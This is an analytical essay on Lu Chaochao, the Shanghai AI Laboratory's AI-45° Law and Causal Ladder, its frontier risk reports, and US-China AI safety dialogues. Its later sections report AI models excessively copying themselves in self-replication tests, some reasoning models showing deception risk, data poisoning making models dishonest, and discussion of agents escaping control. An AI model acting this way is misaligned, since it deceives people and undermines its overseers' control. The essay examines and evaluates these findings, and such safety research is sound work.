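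There is some circumstantial evidence that the scientists brought about the change, but Chinese leaders also had reasons and advisers of their own. The scientists had presented their Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials, and Geoffrey Hinton separately met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings do not specify which risks came up. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017. Its memo also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning about "reckless competition among countries" at the 2025 World Economic Forum, months before the Shanghai dialogue.

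The ITU made the clearest claim of influence. It wrote that statements from unofficial dialogues had informed later official negotiations, and gave the Ditchley and Beijing texts as examples. It did not claim that the statements decided those negotiations, and its claim does not cover Shanghai or London. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the dialogues with fostering scientific consensus on extreme risks and advocating international standards. Neither achievement shows that governments have adopted what the dialogues proposed.

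The United States and China resumed official talks only in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to them in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, as Xiao Qian (2026) recounted in Foreign Policy. The previous round was in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and the scientists met in Venice, Shanghai and London before the next one. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported the start of the new dialogue in September.

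Xiao, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, saw the two countries beginning to agree on at least the importance of AI safety. She cited recent public remarks by the heads of leading laboratories in both countries about preparing for artificial general intelligence. One of them was Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who had signed the Venice statement. She wanted talks to manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep the rivalry over AI from causing a crisis, though she did not expect them to end the strategic competition. The London measures would fit within those aims. The Shanghai red lines would require much more of both governments, because each would have to let outsiders verify what its developers were doing.

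## What Lu has said about safety and China's contribution

Searches under the English and Chinese (陆超超) forms of Lu's name found no talk, interview or article in which he discusses China's part in AI safety. The statement of interests on his homepage is in his own words, but it is about causal machine learning. The evidence for his views on safety is a few papers he co-wrote and one news article about him.

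Two of the papers are the best guide to what Lu thinks, though neither shows which sentences are his. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has four authors, with Lu second. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had two overall technical leads, Lu and Shao Jing. Its update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists him eighteenth of 21 authors, and he was one of many contributors to the Singapore research agenda of 2025.

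### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed the law at a Shanghai conference in July 2024. That December he set it out in a paper with Yang Chao, Lu and Wang Yingchun. Yang and Lu had signed the Venice statement three months earlier.

The law is a rule for developers to follow, not an observed pattern. On a chart of safety against capability, a 45° line marks the path on which both improve at the same rate. Yang and colleagues think the field has fallen far below this line because developers build a model first and patch its weaknesses later. They call the resulting systems, which are powerful but fragile, "crippled AI".

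The authors allow departures from the 45° line within a "defined range", but they don't say what that range is. The idea that balance matters over the long run comes from Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), which says short-term fluctuations are acceptable but AI should not stay above or below the line for long. This makes too much safety a fault as well, whereas the paper places all the danger below the line. A developer could cite the Xinhua account as a reason to do less on safety.

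The paper draws directly on the dialogues, citing both the five Beijing red lines and the Venice statement. It places the red lines in the lower right of the chart, where capability is high and safety low. Its "yellow line" works like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. The paper presents it as an extension of existing company policies, such as Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities.

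Putting the red lines on this chart changes what they mean. The Beijing line on replication forbids the ability itself, but on the chart a model with that ability could be close to the 45° line, outside the red region, if its safety were high enough. This approach allows useful but dangerous abilities, but relies heavily on the safety score.

### The Causal Ladder

The paper's practical proposal, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", is closer to Lu's research. It adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions on three rungs: which things occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if something had been different. Yang and colleagues match a layer of safety techniques to each rung.

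In approximate alignment, the model learns from data to behave in ways that people approve of. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, developers train it on questions paired with good answers. The model may then refuse a request for poison because it resembles requests it has seen refused, but comply when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way.

If a model is **intervenable**, people can inspect its reasoning, change something and see what follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability alter a model's internal features and watch its behaviour. If suppressing one feature stops the model from lying, that is much better evidence that the feature contributes to lying than a correlation between the two would be.

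A **reflectable** model considers for itself what would have happened if it had chosen differently. One method is to give it a world model, an internal representation of how its actions affect its surroundings. An agent about to delete some files could then work out that this would also delete the only backup, and stop.

The authors placed OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the most advanced reasoning models, at a basic form of the reflectable layer because it checked policies and safety while reasoning. They expect systems that act autonomously or work with other AI systems to depend most on this layer. Lu has also co-written related work, including a study on probing language models for self-consciousness, which the paper cites, and one on rewarding models for metacognition, or monitoring their own thinking. *CauProphet* (2026), a paper on causal cognition in AI agents, lists the second in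 its references.

The ladder matches Pearl's only loosely. Pearl's rungs rank the questions a reasoner can answer about the world. Yang and colleagues put training from human feedback on the second rung because people intervene in the training, but a model trained this way doesn't necessarily understand interventions any better. Their ladder is more useful for sorting safety techniques than for explaining why they work, and they left testing it empirically to future work.

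### What the angle measures

A 45° angle is meaningful only if both axes share a scale. Suppose a developer's new model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, up from 40%, and refuses 80% of harmful requests, up from 70%. Capability has risen by 20 points and safety by 10, so the path climbs at about 27° and safety is lagging. If the developer instead measures the same model's capability by the length of task it can finish, which has risen from two hours to four, the 10-point gain in safety is plotted against a two-hour gain in capability. The angle is then about 79°, and safety appears far ahead.

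Yang and colleagues offer no units for either axis. Lu's team partly filled this gap in the 2025 risk report by putting numbers on a similar chart. For each capability test, they gave the weakest model 0 and the strongest 1, placed the others in between, and averaged the results. Their safety scores are separate rates. In a simulation of online fraud, for example, the score was one minus the share of simulated users who lost money to AI fraudsters.

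Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they don't share a unit. The capability score also depends on which other models are in the test. For example, a model that scores 60 on a benchmark where the weakest model scores 20 and the strongest scores 80 has a capability score of 0.67. With a safety score of 0.6, it falls just below the 45° line. If the researchers add a model that scores 100, the first model's capability score drops to 0.5 and it moves above the line, even though it is no safer than before.

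A better scale might be based on expected harm. If a model fails once in 100 uses and each failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per use. A stronger model whose failures cost $10 million would have to fail only once in 1,000 uses to keep the loss the same. On a chart of success rates, that tenfold improvement would barely show, because the rate rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. Measuring harm would give the law a definite meaning, but someone would have to estimate the damage from failures that have not happened yet.

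The researchers proposed preliminary thresholds for deciding when a model needed attention, instead of using the angle. For self-replication, a safety score below 0.4 would trigger an early warning, whatever the model's capability. A fixed threshold is cruder than the law but much easier for a regulator to apply.

### What the laboratory found

The 2025 report covered 18 models and seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI agents. The researchers sorted the results into green, yellow, and red zones, except for collusion, for which they set no thresholds. Green allowed routine use, yellow required stronger safeguards, and red meant suspending development or deployment.

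They found no model in the red zone. Most models were green on deception, but several reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow on persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. The team finished testing on 10 July 2025, less than two weeks before the Shanghai dialogue began. Lu signed a statement there that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control. The team's results are compatible with that statement but milder in tone.

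The self-replication tests also bear on the Causal Ladder. An AI agent ran an overloaded computer service and could create copies of itself to cope, and the researchers recorded how often it made far too many. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-8b was 50% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. For the larger Qwen3-32b, the rates were 80% and 100%. Reasoning seems to have helped, as a reflectable layer would suggest, but not nearly enough. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies, which the researchers attributed mainly to its safety training.

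Newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This supports the law's premise that capability is advancing faster than safety, though the evidence comes from the laboratory that proposed the law.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues updated five of the risk areas with 13 newer models and also tested remedies. Contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data made it dishonest in unrelated areas. A new training method reduced how far models shifted their opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. Safety reminders helped much less with agents that were changing their own memory and tools. They also found that models consistently failed hacking challenges that required long planning, but the British tests of December 2026 have made that result out of date.

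Both reports call AI safety a global public good, the central phrase of the Venice statement, and urge collective action. This appeal is the closest Lu's joint papers on frontier risk come to a political position, and it gives no country a special role.

### Singapore and the "Chinese solution"

The news article about Lu concerns the Singapore Conference on AI, which brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. Xinhua Silk Road, a service of China's state news agency, reported that he was on a panel called "The Spectrum of AI Risks". Its reporter, Dai Linlin, wrote that Lu discussed research directions for safe AI with other experts and shared the AI-45° Law, "contributing a Chinese solution". That phrase is Dai's, and the article doesn't quote Lu, so it is evidence of how state media wanted to present his work rather than of his own view.

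Dai also describes a talk on the laboratory's safety technology that Zhou gave at the Venice dialogue. Dai writes that the talk attracted "extensive attention" from academics and industry abroad, but quotes no foreign participant on either event.

The research agenda from the Singapore meeting gives a better idea of what Lu's side of the exchange could have influenced. The first draft came from an eight-member committee that included three founders of the dialogues (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin) and Xue Lan, who had signed at Venice. Participants then commented over several rounds. The agenda divides the technical work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It leaves out policy research.

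They also looked for research that competitors could share without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. Their first example was carefully defined risk thresholds. These resemble the laboratory's yellow line, but Western developers already had such thresholds. The agenda's three-part structure came from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, and its proposals drew on work by the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Lu may well have improved the text, but there is little sign that the AI-45° Law shaped it.

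### Are Chinese ideas shaping the field?

Dai goes further, writing that the law and the idea of building inherently safe AI have consolidated a broad international consensus. Zhou made a more modest claim in a July 2026 interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, saying that Chinese scholars were gaining influence in international academic discussion (Fan Jialai and Jiang Haixiao, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*). He also praised China's leaders for sticking to a policy of balancing development and safety while American parties swung back and forth. He now compares that balance to mountain climbing, in which every step up needs a safe foothold, and rejects the comparison to a tug of war.

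Zhou's claim about scholars is well supported. Chinese scientists helped found the dialogues and draft the Singapore agenda, and at least four people from Lu's laboratory contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Dai's claim about ideas is much weaker. The AI-45° Law combines red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on, thresholds like those in Western company policies, and a ladder from a US-based computer scientist. Better evidence would be a foreign developer or regulator adopting the law, or using the laboratory's thresholds to decide whether to release a model. Neither Dai nor Zhou gives an example.

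### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Chinese and Western speakers can agree on "AI safety" while meaning different things, which is part of the difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In policy, it can refer to political control of content, data protection, or national strength, as well as the dangers that worried the scientists at Venice and Shanghai.

Sceptics can point to the government's priorities. MERICS noted that China was absent in November 2024 when AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU first met as a network. China has since backed its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that it probably did so mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. The scientist Gong Ke put development first more plainly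 in October 2026. The headline of Xu Luyi's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview for the Chinese magazine Caixin, gives his view that failing to develop AI is the greatest *insecurity*. Gong wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs, but he doesn't think the search for absolute safety should stop progress.

Those who see a shared concern can point to the risks that Chinese researchers now study. Lü Qian (2026), in *从“说错话”到“做错事”*, reported that experts at a Chinese forum saw attention moving from AI that says the wrong thing to AI agents that do the wrong thing. Shao Jing, Lu's co-lead on the 2025 report, told the forum that agents using a computer fell for risky links 50–80% of the time without guardrails and 20–50% of the time with them. She also warned that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could lose their original alignment after a few rounds. Wang Chen and Gao Boyuan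 (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, reported that speakers at a separate forum in Shanghai that July discussed emergency plans for agents that escape control.

Industry is involved too. Staff at the AI developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

Forums and voluntary frameworks require little commitment, and researchers' worries are not government policy, though in China they can influence it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on the policy analyst Matt Sheehan's argument that the "world of ideas" helps inspire and shape Chinese policy. Xue Lan, for example, discussed AI's risks and China's responsibility for governing them with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in an interview that Pekingnology covered in 2026. China is also not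 alone in having mixed motives. Carnegie noted that the American government was stressing opportunity over safety as well, and a state that joins safety work to gain influence may still build useful tests.

Lu's laboratory works with both meanings of safety. Dai's article opens with students there trying to trip up language models with questions about a non-existent African desert and about allergy medicine in pregnancy. These questions test whether a model gets its facts right, whereas the tests in the risk reports Lu worked on check whether it deceives people or copies itself. Yang and colleagues generally treat trustworthiness as a broad form of safety, so progress on either kind of test could count as a move up the vertical axis. A developer could therefore move towards the 45° line by correcting factual errors without making its models less deceptive. To prevent this, the laboratory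 would have to score the extreme risks separately, as it already does in its frontier risk reports.
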